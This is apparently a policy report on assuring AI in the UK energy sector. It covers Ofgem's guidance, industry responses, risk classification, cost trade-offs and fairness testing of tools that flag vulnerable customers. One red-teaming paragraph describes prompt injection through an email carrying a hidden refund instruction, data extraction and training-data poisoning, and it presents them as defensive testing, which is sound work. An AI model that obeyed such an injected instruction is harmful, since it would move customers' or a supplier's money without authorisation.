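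Among companies that use AI, the baseline would matter most to licensees too small to fall under the current regulations. A small generator that uses AI to decide when to export power might have to show that outsiders cannot tamper with the AI. The baseline would still not cover a large part of assurance, since a secure model can produce inaccurate forecasts.

The Energy Independence Bill could also extend Ofgem's regulation to energy brokers and price comparison websites, which do not need a supply licence. Many of them could use AI to recommend contracts. According to News Anyway's *Ofgem opens consultation on how many energy complaint resolution providers there should* (2026), the government intends to make Ofgem the regulator of these intermediaries. Ofgem could then set rules for them, investigate them and make sure they are authorised. This depends on Parliament passing the relevant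 parts of the bill and on the government bringing them into force.

Today, Ofgem can advise a comparison website to check that its AI does not steer people to the tariff that pays the highest commission. With the new powers, it could make a rule about this and investigate a website that broke it.

The government also plans to give Ofgem new enforcement powers over the companies it already regulates. In an April 2026 press release, *Ofgem transformed to strengthen protections for energy consumers*, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero promised that Ofgem would be able to enforce consumer law directly, without a lengthy court process, and ban executives' bonuses when companies break the rules. Neither power is specific to AI, but both would give boards another reason to ask how well their company's chatbot or repayment model works.

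### Whether voluntary guidance becomes binding in practice

In its response to the draft ethical AI guidance, Energy UK supported Ofgem's intention not to impose new requirements, but some of its members thought the draft was more prescriptive than Ofgem seemed to intend. For instance, the draft included expectations that organisations would appoint an AI officer and that boards and senior managers would drive AI strategy. Energy UK argued that such details implied one particular way of running a company.

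Energy UK asked Ofgem to use softer language, such as "could be" instead of "should be", and to base its good practices on what companies had found to work. It also asked Ofgem to confirm that failure to follow the guidance would not in itself lead to compliance action, pointing out that other guidance is used for compliance purposes.

In its response to the consultation on 20 May 2025, Ofgem reported broad support for the guidance. Some critics wanted less prescription, while others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. Ofgem believed it had fully addressed the concerns by clarifying the purpose, scope and effect of the text.

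Ofgem softened some of the wording. In the current edition, it only asks companies to consider the benefits of appointing someone such as an AI officer, and describes board-level strategy as typical of large and medium-sized organisations. But in an example about customers' data, it still advises that boards and senior managers "should" drive strategies for safe and fair AI.

Energy UK got less than it wanted on the guidance's legal effect. The December 2024 draft stated an aim of avoiding additional requirements on licensees. In the first edition, Ofgem replaced this with a statement that the guidance gives context specific to AI and complements the existing rules, which is compatible with the earlier aim but is a weaker reassurance. In the foreword, Jonathan Brearley, then Ofgem's chief executive, added that the regulator had not ruled out going further.

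Guidance can influence an enforcement case even if it isn't binding. If Ofgem investigated whether the supplier with the repayment model had treated customers unfairly, it would have to decide what fair treatment required in that case, because the fairness condition is general. Its investigators would naturally ask whether the supplier had assessed the risks, tested the model and monitored the results, all of which appear in the ethical AI guidance. A supplier that had done none of these would need a very good explanation of how it had protected customers. Any penalty would still be for breaking the licence condition.

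In the current edition of its guidance, Ofgem reserves the right to consider whether a company followed AI standards and frameworks when assessing its compliance. This can help companies as well as hurt them, since a supplier that followed a recognised standard has evidence that it took its duties seriously. But a company that followed every piece of advice could still be in breach if its model treated customers unfairly. Taking part in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab doesn't give a company immunity either, because participants remain responsible for their own compliance.

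Energy UK is right that voluntary guidance can put real pressure on companies, especially cautious ones that would rather appoint an AI officer than explain to a regulator why they don't have one. But its request goes too far if it means that Ofgem should ignore the guidance when it investigates harm, because a regulator can hardly disregard its own published view of good practice. Ofgem could better protect companies by stating plainly that they may use other methods if they can show equally good results, and that it will not act against a company merely for choosing a different method.

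Energy UK also asked what would happen if Ofgem later made the guidance enforceable. Licensees would have to follow it while their unlicensed competitors would not, which could distort competition and put some consumers at greater risk. This is a strong argument against simply copying the guidance into licences. The planned powers over brokers and comparison websites would only partly solve this problem, because they would not cover most technology vendors.

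### Whether energy needs its own guidance

Many of the duties in the repayment case come from general law, and general AI standards already exist. Ofgem asked in June whether these were enough. In 2025, after Ofgem turned the government's five AI principles into four of its own, some Energy UK members had feared that separate principles for energy would discourage innovation and leave customers wondering why an energy company's AI treated them differently from a bank's.

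The consultancy Oxera takes a middle position and proposes an "additionality test", under which Ofgem would write rules only for risks unique to the energy market and would not duplicate rules that already apply across the economy. It also wants Ofgem to clarify how companies and their AI suppliers share accountability.

The test is useful, though it gives different results for different parts of the same tool. In the repayment case, the customer has the same right to challenge an automated decision as they would with a bank, so Ofgem could refer to the existing guidance. The effect of an unaffordable plan is more specific to energy, because a customer may leave the heating off in winter. Ofgem could usefully explain how a supplier should check for that. The case for sector guidance is stronger still for a model that controls batteries, because no general standard can specify how large a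 forecasting error the electricity network can safely absorb.

Some of Oxera's other proposals would go well beyond voluntary guidance. It wants Ofgem to mandate continuous monitoring and to replace vague requirements such as "algorithmic fairness" with quantitative limits based on risk. Companies would know what was required of them, but someone would have to choose the limits, and a limit that is easy to measure may not protect customers. For example, a supplier could keep its average repayment below a set share of income while giving a few hundred households repayment plans they could not afford.

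Ofgem would also need enough experts to set such limits and keep them up to date. In November 2026, it responded to an independent review of its skills, which had stressed how important it was to attract and develop specialists in data, digital technology and engineering. Detailed numerical limits would be risky until Ofgem has more of these specialists.

Frontier Economics is more cautious than Oxera. It advises Ofgem against setting universal error rates, or creating a new assurance regime before the evidence justifies one. It would start with a common language, worked examples and proportionate expectations about evidence, then add to the current frameworks only where a material gap appeared. Its paper *AI in energy* suggests that companies compare several ways to configure and control an AI tool and choose the one with the greatest overall value for consumers and the energy system. This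 would be a good discipline, but in the repayment case, the best plan overall might recover the most debt and keep bills low for everyone else while harming a small group of disabled customers. The supplier would still owe those customers its legal duties.

*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the trade association techUK, calls for regulators to publish shared expectations for AI assurance, supported by clearer ones for each sector and use. It also notes that most organisations running critical infrastructure buy their AI instead of building it, and that reusable evidence would reduce costs. A vendor that sells the same fault detection software to electricity, water and rail companies could then prepare one set of evidence on how the software works. An electricity network would still have to test the software on its own equipment, because software that works well on water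 pumps may not work well on transformers.

The best approach is probably for Ofgem to rely on general standards for matters such as documentation and record-keeping, and to use its own guidance to explain what counts as good evidence when an AI system affects energy supply, prices or a household's ability to stay warm. This guidance could be quite short.

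## Deciding how much assurance a use of AI needs

An AI system that controls a substation needs more thorough testing than a spell checker, because testing it too lightly would be dangerous and testing every AI tool as thoroughly would waste a lot of money. In June Ofgem called for proportionate assurance but did not give a method for deciding how much each use needs.

A company can still build a reasonable method from Ofgem's existing guidance and the responses to the June call. The company lists its AI systems, records each one's purpose and owner, judges what harm each could do, and then decides what evidence to require.

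### Listing every system

An AI inventory is a list of all the AI systems a company uses. The systems it built itself are easy to find, because somebody approved a budget for them. But most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI, often as part of other software. An energy supplier might have bought a billing package in 2021 and received an AI feature in a routine update five years later, without anyone deciding to use AI.

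The company therefore has to ask its vendors which products contain AI, what the AI does and which model it runs on. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the vendor has most reason to answer. techUK calls the purchasing decision a valuable governance checkpoint for similar reasons.

The inventory should include each tool's underlying model because tools from different vendors may run on the same one. If the provider changes that model, all of those tools may behave differently. Frontier Economics suggests that guidance could cover how companies identify and report these shared dependencies.

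Ofgem's ethical AI guidance defines "shadow AI" as AI that people use for work without the organisation's knowledge or authorisation. This use won't appear in any contract. An engineer might paste a fault report into a public chatbot for a summary, and so send confidential details about the network to an outside company. If managers threaten to discipline anyone who admits to this, few people will, and the resulting list of AI uses will be too incomplete to be useful. Managers will probably learn more by asking which tasks people use AI for and offering an approved tool for the common ones.

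Ofgem's definition of AI is broad enough to include an email spam filter. Giving trivial tools a single line in the inventory is still better than leaving them out, because leaving a tool out means deciding it is harmless before anyone has looked at it.

The inventories could also be useful outside the company. techUK wants government and regulators to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it, which would be hard if the operators didn't know themselves.

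### Recording the purpose and the owner

"Summarises a customer's previous calls so that the call handler can answer faster" is a more useful statement of an AI tool's purpose than "customer service AI", because it is specific enough to show when someone starts using the tool for something else. If the debt team began to rely on the same summaries when deciding whose home should get a prepayment meter, a missing sentence about a customer's illness could do serious harm. The company would then need much more evidence that the tool works, even though the software would be the same.

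Each system also needs an owner inside the company. For higher-impact uses, Frontier Economics thinks a company should be able to explain who approved the main design choices, who can change them and who owns the results. These may be different people. For example, a vendor might be able to change the chatbot's instructions while the head of billing is responsible for what it tells customers. The inventory should show who has each role, because the head of billing needs to hear about a change before it goes live.

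### Judging what could go wrong

Ofgem describes risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. It expects companies to put more effort into managing a risk when the harm is more likely or would matter more, whether it falls on consumers, the energy system or the fairness of the market. It suggests that companies record their assessment, and that a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, may help with some uses.

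The likelihood is the difficult part, because nobody knows how often a new AI system will fail. It is easier to begin with four things the company can judge before it has any test results:

- Harm: how bad the worst realistic mistake would be.
- Reach: how many people or how much equipment a mistake could affect before someone stops it.
- Autonomy: what the system can do without a person's approval.
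- Reversibility: whether the company can undo the damage, and how quickly.

The answers differ greatly between a tool that summarises documents, a chatbot that answers billing questions and a system that switches network equipment on and off.

| | Document summariser | Billing chatbot | Network switching system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An employee misses an important point | A customer overpays or misses out on help with a debt | Power cuts, damaged equipment or injuries |
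| Reach | Usually one employee at a time | Thousands of customers a week | Everyone on that part of the network, and perhaps neighbouring parts |
| Autonomy | None, since an employee decides how to use the summary | Answers customers without approval | Operates equipment without approval, within set limits |
| Reversibility | Easy while the original document exists | The company can refund money, but the customer may already have gone without heating | The company can restore power but cannot undo an injury |
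| Evidence to require | A short record, a check on sample summaries and a rule about confidential documents | Tests on realistic queries from different groups of customers, a working route to a person and regular reviews of errors | Extensive tests of the whole system, independent review, a proven fallback and close monitoring |

Autonomy is often the easiest of the four to change. Frontier Economics gives the example of an energy trading tool that could produce a forecast, recommend a trade for someone to approve, or carry out trades itself within limits. The forecasting model might be the same in all three cases. A company that lacks the evidence to let the tool trade could start with recommendations, compare them with what its traders did, and give the tool more authority as the evidence builds.

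The consultancy also considers how predictable a system is. Engineers can test a fairly deterministic tool by checking that known inputs produce the expected outputs. A generative system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, may answer two nearly identical questions differently, so the company has to examine the full range of answers, including rare but serious mistakes, rather than rely on a single correct one. A chatbot may therefore need more evidence than its modest powers would suggest.

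### Setting the evidence

Before testing starts, the company should write down what evidence it requires. Otherwise a team three weeks from launch will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

For the summariser, the evidence could fit on one page and reuse the company's existing software checks. Frontier Economics wants more evidence for higher-impact uses, enough for the company, its board and Ofgem to understand the expected benefit, what would happen without the AI, and which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. The evidence should also show how the system performs, when the company will reconsider using it, and how the company treats customers harmed by a mistake. A coherent record of the decision, supported by tests and analysis, would be enough, and the consultancy does not insist on a single large numerical model.

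Respondents to Ofgem's consultation on its technical sandbox also wanted requirements to vary with risk, and to be more rigorous for uses that affect critical national infrastructure or system-critical operations. Stricter requirements for these uses are probably the least controversial part of proportionality. It's harder to decide how much assurance the billing chatbot needs, because it can't cause a blackout but interacts with far more people than the switching system's operators do.

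### Frontier Economics' "deployment optimisation"

Frontier Economics calls its method for such cases "deployment optimisation". A company would compare several versions of a chatbot and pick the one with the greatest overall value, rather than only asking whether to use a chatbot at all. The versions might differ in the information the chatbot can access, the actions it can take, the level of uncertainty at which it refers a customer to a person, or how customers can correct a mistake.

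Frontier Economics weighs the benefits of each version against three kinds of cost. Downside risk covers errors, unfairness, operational failures and other harm. Control costs are what the company spends on reducing that risk, plus any benefit it gives up by making the service slower or harder to use. Input costs include data, computing, suppliers and staff. The costs exclude legal duties because a company cannot trade them off. It has to discard any version that would break the law, however much money it would save.

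An invented example shows how the comparison works. A supplier receives 100,000 billing queries a month, and each wrong answer costs £60 on average. Staff cost £4 a query and get 2% wrong. An AI chatbot costs £0.50 a query and gets 3% wrong. The supplier could also have the chatbot process every query and pass the hardest 20% to staff, which would reduce the error rate to 1.5%.

| Version | Cost of answering | Wrong answers | Cost of wrong answers | Total per month |
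|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | £400,000 | 2,000 | £120,000 | £520,000 |
| AI alone | £50,000 | 3,000 | £180,000 | £230,000 |
| AI, with the hardest 20% also passed to staff | £130,000 | 1,500 | £90,000 | £220,000 |

The combination is cheapest and makes the fewest mistakes. The supplier spends £80,000 more on staff than it would with AI alone, which prevents 1,500 wrong answers at about £53 each. If a wrong answer cost less than that, AI alone would be cheapest.

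The supplier should find out whether a wrong answer costs £60 or only £45. It should also check the other numbers, because £10,000 is a narrow margin. Hard queries probably take staff longer than average ones, and if they cost more than £4.50 each instead of £4, AI alone is the cheapest choice. The same is true if the combined error rate is 1.7% instead of 1.5%, and a test on 2,000 queries could not reliably tell those two rates apart. But no plausible correction of this size would make staff alone the cheapest choice.

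The result also depends on whose costs the supplier counts. Suppose that £20 of the £60 falls on the supplier, through refunds and repeat calls, and £40 falls on the customer. If the supplier counted only its own costs, it would estimate £110,000 for AI alone and £160,000 for the combination, and would choose AI alone even though it makes twice as many mistakes. Frontier Economics avoids this by including harm to consumers even when the company doesn't pay for it. An assurance reviewer should therefore check how the supplier arrived at the £60 before checking the arithmetic.

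### Harms that are hard to price

Some of the £60 is easy to estimate, such as the cost of the ten minutes a call handler spends correcting a bill. It is much harder to put a price on a week of worry about a debt that doesn't exist, or on an elderly customer's decision to turn off the heating. Frontier Economics accepts that companies need not convert every effect into money and can combine numbers with scenarios and qualitative judgement. This is sensible, but it makes the method less decisive than the table suggests, because two honest teams could weigh the harm of an unheated home differently and recommend different chatbots.

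The average can also hide a few very bad cases. Perhaps 1,450 of the combined system's 1,500 wrong answers a month cost £10 each, because the customer notices the mistake and calls back, while the other 50 cost £1,510 each. The average is still £60. The supplier would see the same £220,000 total as if every mistake had been a moderate nuisance, even though 50 households a month were suffering serious harm.

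Passing the hardest queries to staff may not help those 50 households, because a wrong answer to an easy question, such as "Will you cut off my supply on Friday?", can still do serious harm. Suppose the supplier also sent staff another 2,000 queries a month that mentioned disconnection, medical equipment or an empty prepayment meter. At £4 each, this would cost £8,000, and it would pay for itself if it prevented six of the 50 serious mistakes. A supplier that looked only at the average error would miss this option.

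In its response to Ofgem, Frontier Economics warns that averages are not enough when a rare event could cause serious harm or when poor results fall mainly on one group. It wants companies to examine how likely and how severe bad outcomes are, and who suffers them. Deployment optimisation can fairly be criticised because "greatest overall value" sounds like a single number, and busy managers may calculate it without examining these risks.

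A company could reduce this danger by first setting a limit on serious harm, then comparing costs only among the versions that stay within it. This would also partly meet Oxera's request for quantitative, risk-based limits, without making Ofgem choose one limit for every company.

### When most customers gain and a few lose

Even a well-designed system will sometimes harm someone. Frontier Economics discusses an AI service that explains bills, compares tariffs and helps people decide whether to switch. Many of its users might otherwise get no advice and stay on a worse tariff, so the service could do a lot of good overall. But it will give some people wrong advice, even after reasonable testing.

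The consultancy would make the company prove the benefit by showing who received help they would not otherwise have had, how many switched, and whether they were still better off once the company had counted errors and later corrections. The company should also find out whether the bad advice is random or falls mostly on people in particular circumstances.

The consultancy then asks separately whether it was reasonable to launch the service on the evidence available at the time, whether the service has since performed as the company assumed, and what the company owes the person who got bad advice. A company may owe a customer a refund even if launching the service was a good decision.

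Banks face a similar problem with fraud. A very sensitive fraud filter catches more thieves but blocks many honest payments, so a bank that tried to stop every fraud would make its payment system unusable. Similarly, one power cut does not show that an electricity network company designed its network badly. Frontier Economics offers these as analogies, not as regulatory precedents.

The separation is useful because, if one wrong answer proved that a chatbot should never have launched, suppliers would use AI only for trivial tasks or pay staff to approve every message. However, it could also give a careless company an excuse. Frontier Economics counts the harm against the decision to launch if the company ignored signs of poor performance, failed to test foreseeable situations, chose weak controls to preserve the benefits or carried on after its assumptions had stopped being true. A large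 overall benefit also cannot excuse a company that broke one of its legal duties.

This argument depends heavily on what counts as "foreseeable". A supplier that never asked whether disabled customers would use its tariff service could sincerely report that it had not foreseen their problems. The written record of the launch decision is therefore important evidence, and it should list the customer groups the team considered as well as the results.

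The consultancy leaves policymakers to decide who should pay for redress. If a company gets only part of the benefit from an AI service but pays for every mistake, it may drop a service that would have helped customers overall, but if it pays for none of the mistakes, it has little reason to prevent them.

### Trying out a case in the AI Reg Lab

A company that is unsure about a difficult use of AI can take it to the AI Reg Lab, Ofgem's table-top exercise. Applicants test a real or hypothetical case against the ethical AI guidance and the wider energy rules, and discuss it with independent experts. Ofgem piloted the lab in February 2025 and made it permanent that October, with a session planned every four months. Ofgem suggests the lab for novel, uncertain or high-impact uses, so a tool that summarises documents would not need it.

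Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) findings, published in April 2026, describe a pilot that an energy company and its innovation partner presented that February. The company wanted to use generative AI to sort old records about equipment in critical national infrastructure and fill in missing information, partly with synthetic (AI-generated) data. The longer-term aim was to support predictive maintenance and a "digital twin", a computer model of the physical equipment.

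The tool's errors could affect safety, though a company might classify it as low risk because it would not switch anything on or off. For example, the AI might fill a gap by estimating that a 1975 transformer dates from 2005, and an engineer who later plans maintenance from that record might leave the transformer alone for years. Participants in the session recognised that synthetic data could introduce safety-critical errors or create false confidence in this way. They wanted clear labels to separate authoritative records from the AI's inferences, an audit trail of what the system changed and why, and a way for engineers to see the system's confidence level for each entry.

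Participants in the same session raised concerns about tools from outside companies, including where a cloud-based language model stores its data, who tests its security, and whether confidential data might leak between customers who share a cloud service. They also noted that experienced staff often have essential knowledge about old equipment that isn't written down. Those people may be the only ones who can spot a wrong guess by the AI, so it would be better to finish the AI's work on the records before they all retire.

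The July 2026 session was about AI that supports investment decisions in critical national infrastructure. According to the findings Ofgem published in August (*AI Reg Lab*, 2026), participants agreed that AI could analyse options and identify trade-offs but that people had to remain accountable for the decision. They thought companies should not rely on AI for a major investment if nobody could explain or challenge its recommendation. AI used for significant capital investments needed stronger validation, assurance and human oversight than lower-risk uses.

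This case shows the risk of giving autonomy too much weight. A large decision that is hard to reverse can justify strong assurance even when a person makes the final choice. Here the AI only makes recommendations, and a committee may spend months discussing them, but a network company that builds a £40 million substation in the wrong town cannot move it, and its customers may pay for it for decades.

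Ofgem presents neither the February nor the July findings as its own position. The lab is most useful for finding questions that a company forgot to ask, but the company still has to answer them.

### What proportionality means for small companies

Ofgem accepts less formal governance at small organisations, but a small company can still run a dangerous system. If a business with six employees lets AI control a large battery, it needs good evidence that the battery will disconnect safely when something goes wrong. The business can manage with fewer committees and less paperwork, since the person who owns the system probably works closely with the person who tests it.

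Fixed costs are a more serious problem. Suppose testing the billing chatbot costs £30,000 whatever the supplier's size. The supplier with 100,000 queries a month saves £300,000 a month by moving from staff alone to the combined system, so it recovers the cost of testing in about three days. A supplier with 2,000 queries a month saves only £6,000 a month and needs five months to recover the cost. If the chatbot changes enough to need new tests twice a year, the small supplier will spend most of its savings on assurance.

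A supplier that can't afford to test a chatbot fully can ask the vendor for the kind of reusable evidence that techUK favours, and then test only what is different about its own tariffs and bills. It could also choose a chatbot that needs less evidence, such as one that drafts answers for staff to check, or one that explains how to read a bill but never discusses debt. If neither option works, it may be better off without the chatbot, since proportionality does not entitle a company to use a risky system merely because it can't afford to test it.

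### How classification goes wrong

It is better to put any system that could cause death or serious injury in the top risk class, whatever its other scores, than to rely on an average. A common shortcut is to score each system from 1 to 5 on harm, reach, autonomy and difficulty of reversal, then average the scores. A tool that advises an engineer whether a reported gas leak can wait until morning might score 5, 1, 1 and 5, while a tool that writes and sends marketing emails might score 1, 5, 5 and 1. The first tool could contribute to an explosion, but both average 3 and so count as medium risk.

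Companies can also miss what a system does as a whole if they classify its parts separately. For example, one team might own a model that forecasts demand, another a tool that turns the forecasts into recommendations, and a third a simple script that carries out the recommendations. Each team can truthfully report that its own part is harmless or contains no AI, but together the parts operate network equipment without human approval. The inventory should therefore show where each system's output goes.

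Human approval can lower a system's classification without making the system safer, because reviewers may defer to the AI or, as Frontier Economics points out, share its biases. The company should lower the classification on the basis of human approval only if it has evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes.

A classification can also go out of date. The billing chatbot may start by explaining bills, then gain access to customers' accounts, and a year later be able to change their payment plans. Each step seems small, and nobody fills in the risk form again. The owner should reclassify the system whenever it gains new permissions, a new purpose or a substantially different model. Frontier Economics also suggests that companies reconsider a higher-impact use after other firms with the same provider suffer a common failure, which is another reason to record the provider in the inventory.

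Finally, the people who want to launch a system often rate its risk themselves, and a low rating saves them weeks of work, so someone outside the project should be able to challenge the rating. But an overly cautious compliance team can rate everything as high risk. If a tool that summarises meeting notes takes four months to approve, employees will use one on their phones instead, and the company will again have AI in use that isn't on its list.

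## Testing a system before launch, including for fairness to customers

Once a company has decided how much evidence an AI system needs, it has to collect that evidence, ideally before any customers or equipment depend on the system. It can use documents, impact assessments, technical tests, red teaming and trials in which its own staff use the whole system. These methods catch different mistakes, so a company that relies on only one will probably miss some.

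### Documents and impact assessments

Written evidence is the easiest to produce. Before any test, developers can record what the system is for, what data they used and where they expect it to fail. In its ethical AI guidance, Ofgem suggests keeping track of each version of a dataset, along with its weaknesses and assumptions. These records can help developers find the cause when a test goes badly. If a model that predicts cable faults does poorly in coastal areas, and the records show that nearly all the training data came from inland, the team knows to check the data first.

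Companies that buy their AI rely on the developer for much of the information about it. If a vendor's document lists no failures, the vendor probably hasn't looked for any. Ofgem wants buyers to be able to find out where a product uses AI, how it can fail, what controls it needs and how to recognise misleading results.

People can have a legal right to make a company erase their personal data, but Ofgem warns that there is currently no practical and robust way to remove data from a trained model. The company might have to delete the model, take the person's records out of the dataset and train a new one. It can avoid much of this by checking before training whether the model needs personal data such as names and call recordings.

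In an impact assessment, the team works out whom the system could harm and how. For a billing chatbot, the team might list customers who speak little English, customers who run medical equipment at home and people who share an account with an abusive partner. Testers can then check what the chatbot does in each case. The assessment cannot show how often a harm will happen, and it can miss harms the team has not thought of, so it helps to have an advice charity read the list.

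None of these documents proves that the system works. A developer may also have written them about last year's version.

### Accuracy

The team measures accuracy by running the system on cases that were not in its training data and comparing the results with the right answers. This method suits forecasting well because the actual outcome eventually becomes known. Ofgem's guidance mentions several kinds of forecast but gives no trial results for them.

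A hypothetical wind farm operator could train a model to forecast its output using data from 2022 to 2024, then test it on all 8,760 hours of 2025. It should not pick the test hours at random from all four years. If the training data include the output at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., the model can easily estimate the output at 3 p.m., and the test will overstate its accuracy. For the same reason, the test should use the weather forecasts that were available at the time, because the operator won't know the actual weather in advance when using the model.

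The AI's average error is 6% of the wind farm's capacity, compared with 8% for the old method. But in the 200 stormiest hours, the AI's error is 22% and the old method's is 15%. Those hours are only about 2% of the year, so they barely affect the average, though they may be when a good forecast matters most.

One of Ofgem's suggestions is to use AI only in particular conditions. If the operator used the old method for the 200 stormy hours and the AI for the rest, the average error would fall only from 6% to 5.8%, but the error in storms would fall by almost a third. This works only if the operator can tell in advance which hours will be stormy. The test also cannot show how either method would perform in a storm worse than any in the data.

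Language models are harder to mark because a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Because its answers vary, testers should ask each question several times. Ofgem also warns that a malfunction can look exactly like normal operation. For example, a chatbot that invents a £75 exit fee will probably sound as confident as one that quotes the real fee. Testers therefore need an answer key written from the tariff documents.

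If a chatbot answers 300 independent test questions without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 1,000 serious mistakes a month at 100,000 queries a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 questions without a serious mistake. For the most dangerous uses, testing the model therefore cannot replace good safeguards around it.

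### Robustness and adversarial testing

A system can be accurate on clean data and still fail when a sensor breaks. Engineers can test its robustness by, for example, freezing a temperature reading, deleting ten minutes of data, or shifting the timestamps by an hour, as could happen when the clocks change. For a battery controller, the right response to a frozen temperature reading may be to stop and hand over to a simpler system, so the test should check whether the controller acts safely as well as whether its answer is accurate.

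Engineers choose these faults from the ones they know about, but red teaming, or adversarial testing, can find new ones. Ofgem describes it as independent reviewers testing the system under realistic conditions for biases as well as vulnerabilities.

Prompt injection is one of the attacks Ofgem lists. A tester might send the supplier an email containing a hidden instruction to refund £500, and see whether the AI that reads it follows the instruction. Testers can also check whether a model has memorised details from its training data, for example by trying to make it reveal a customer's address. Data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, is harder to find by testing. The poisoned model may behave normally until it receives one particular input, so the company also has to check where the training data came from and who could change it.

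A red team should include people who know the energy business. A debt adviser, for example, may get a chatbot to tell a customer that she has to accept a prepayment meter when she doesn't. That error is much worse than the embarrassing swearing a security expert may provoke.

The number of weaknesses a red team finds is a minimum, because the team may have missed others. If it finds none, the company has learned only that these testers found nothing with the time and access they had, so the report should state both. Red teaming also does not measure how often customers will run into a problem, because testers deliberately look for problems, unlike most customers.

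### Trials with staff and controls

A cautious way to start testing the whole system is to run it in shadow mode, where the AI receives live data but nobody acts on its output. A network company can compare the AI's recommendations with what its control room did. However, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. If the AI recommends discharging a large battery and nobody does it, the company does not learn how the discharge would have affected voltage and market prices.

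The company can use a simulator to study those effects and test its staff. In a hypothetical trial, control room operators see 600 AI recommendations, including 60 that testers have deliberately made wrong. The operators catch 42 of the 60, or 70%. If the real AI gives bad advice 2% of the time and operators miss the same 30% of it, they would follow bad advice on about 0.6% of all recommendations.

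That figure is probably too low. One recommendation in ten was wrong in the trial, so the operators had good reason to stay alert. They may pay less attention when only one in fifty is wrong. The AI's real mistakes may also be subtler than those the testers invented. A longer trial with fewer and more realistic mistakes would give better evidence, though it would take more of the operators' time.

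Ofgem wants companies to train operators to notice when a system malfunctions and know how to intervene. The simplest way to test this is to switch off the AI halfway through a simulated shift. If nobody can run the network without it, the company does not have the fallback described in its risk assessment.

### An AI that flags vulnerable customers

An average can hide unfairness, just as it hid the wind model's trouble with storms. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 customers, of whom 8,000 are vulnerable and need extra help. Its AI flags 11,400 people as vulnerable, 6,800 correctly and 4,600 wrongly. About 60% of its flags are therefore correct, and it finds 85% of the vulnerable customers.

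The supplier could also truthfully announce that the tool classifies 94% of customers correctly, but that figure is almost meaningless because a tool that flagged no one would be right about 92% of them.

The tool relies heavily on detailed consumption data, so the test team looks separately at vulnerable customers who don't have smart meters.

| Vulnerable customers | Total | Found | Missed | Miss rate |
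|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smart meters | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| With smart meters | 7,000 | 6,200 | 800 | 11% |
| All | 8,000 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 15% |

People without smart meters make up one eighth of the vulnerable customers but one third of those the tool misses. The overall miss rate of 15% doesn't show this difference because most of the vulnerable customers have smart meters. The tool would have to find another 286 vulnerable customers without smart meters to match its miss rate for those who have them.

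The supplier could set the tool to require less evidence before flagging customers without smart meters. It would then find more vulnerable customers but also wrongly flag more people. That may be worthwhile, because a wrong flag here leads to little more than an unnecessary phone call, while a vulnerable customer whom the tool misses may get no warning before a power cut. At five minutes each, calling all 4,600 wrongly flagged customers would take about 380 hours.

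A different threshold will not help much if the tool has almost no information about these people. Ofgem suggests reaching digitally excluded customers in other ways, including by working with other organisations. A local charity or an engineer who visits the home may notice what the data doesn't show. The supplier should test these routes too, rather than assume they fill the gap.

### Finding out who is vulnerable, and how many people to check

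The example assumes that the supplier knows which customers are vulnerable. In practice, a supplier might check the tool's results against its Priority Services Register, but many people who need help have never joined it. If the tool correctly identified one of them, the test would count this as a mistake. The tool could even get a better score by missing the same people the register misses.

A better way is to sample customers, whether or not the tool flagged them, and find out about their circumstances by phone, by letter or in person. But the group of most interest may be very small. In the example, vulnerable customers without smart meters are 1% of all customers, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them.

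If the team identified 50 such customers and the tool had found 30 of them, the detection rate in the sample would be 60%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have shifted the result, would run from about 46% to 72%. If the tool had found 300 out of 500, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 56% to 64%.

Testing ten times as many people makes the interval only about three times narrower, so greater precision requires a much larger sample. How much precision the supplier needs depends on the decision. The sample of 50 is enough to show that the tool does worse for this group than the 89% it achieves for customers with smart meters, which is reason enough to stop the launch and look for the cause. But it is too small to check whether a small change to the tool has helped. If the tool found four out of five people in an even smaller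 group, the interval would run from about 38% to 96%, too wide to be of much use to the supplier.

A random sample of all customers would have to include about 50,000 people to find 500 who are vulnerable and have no smart meter. If 10,000 customers have no smart meter, the team could instead contact 5,000 of them and expect to find about 500 who are vulnerable. It would then have to weight the results before calculating any overall figure, because it deliberately oversampled customers without smart meters.

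The team should also choose which customer groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one false alarm even when the tool works equally well for everyone. A surprising gap is a good reason to collect a new sample before either dismissing the gap as chance or redesigning the tool.

### Different meanings of a fair result

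So far, fairness has meant that the tool should find vulnerable people equally well in every group. The supplier might also want the tool's flags to be equally reliable in every group, but a tool usually cannot meet both standards.

Two hypothetical towns have 10,000 customers each, of whom 2,000 are vulnerable in the first town and 500 in the second. In both towns, the tool finds 85% of the vulnerable customers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In the first town, it makes 1,700 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, so 81% of its flags are right. In the second, it makes 425 correct flags and 475 wrong ones, so only 47% are right. The tool treats individuals in the two towns equally well if fairness is measured by how often it finds vulnerable customers and wrongly flags others, but very unequally if it is measured by the share of flags that are right.

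More testing cannot remove this conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. The supplier has to decide which mistake does more harm. When a flag leads to an offer of help, the miss rate matters most. If the same software flagged people for suspected meter tampering, a wrong flag could lead the supplier to accuse an innocent customer, so false alarms would matter more. The supplier should write down this choice before testing, as with its other criteria.

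### Prices and customer segments

Energy companies can also use AI for segmentation, which means dividing customers into groups and treating the groups differently. A supplier might offer cheap tariffs by email to people who often use its app and send everyone else a standard letter. Even if the AI never receives anyone's age, the group that gets the letter could be mostly older people. So the test has to cover who ends up in each group and what they get, as well as which data went in.

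Prices need a finer comparison. Suppose a supplier uses AI to set a personal fixed tariff for each customer, and its offers to disabled customers cost £60 a year more on average. When the supplier compares them with others who use similar amounts of energy at similar times, the gap falls to £25. The other £35 reflects when people use energy, which may affect what it costs to supply them. That £35 could still be unfair to someone who has to run medical equipment at six in the evening.

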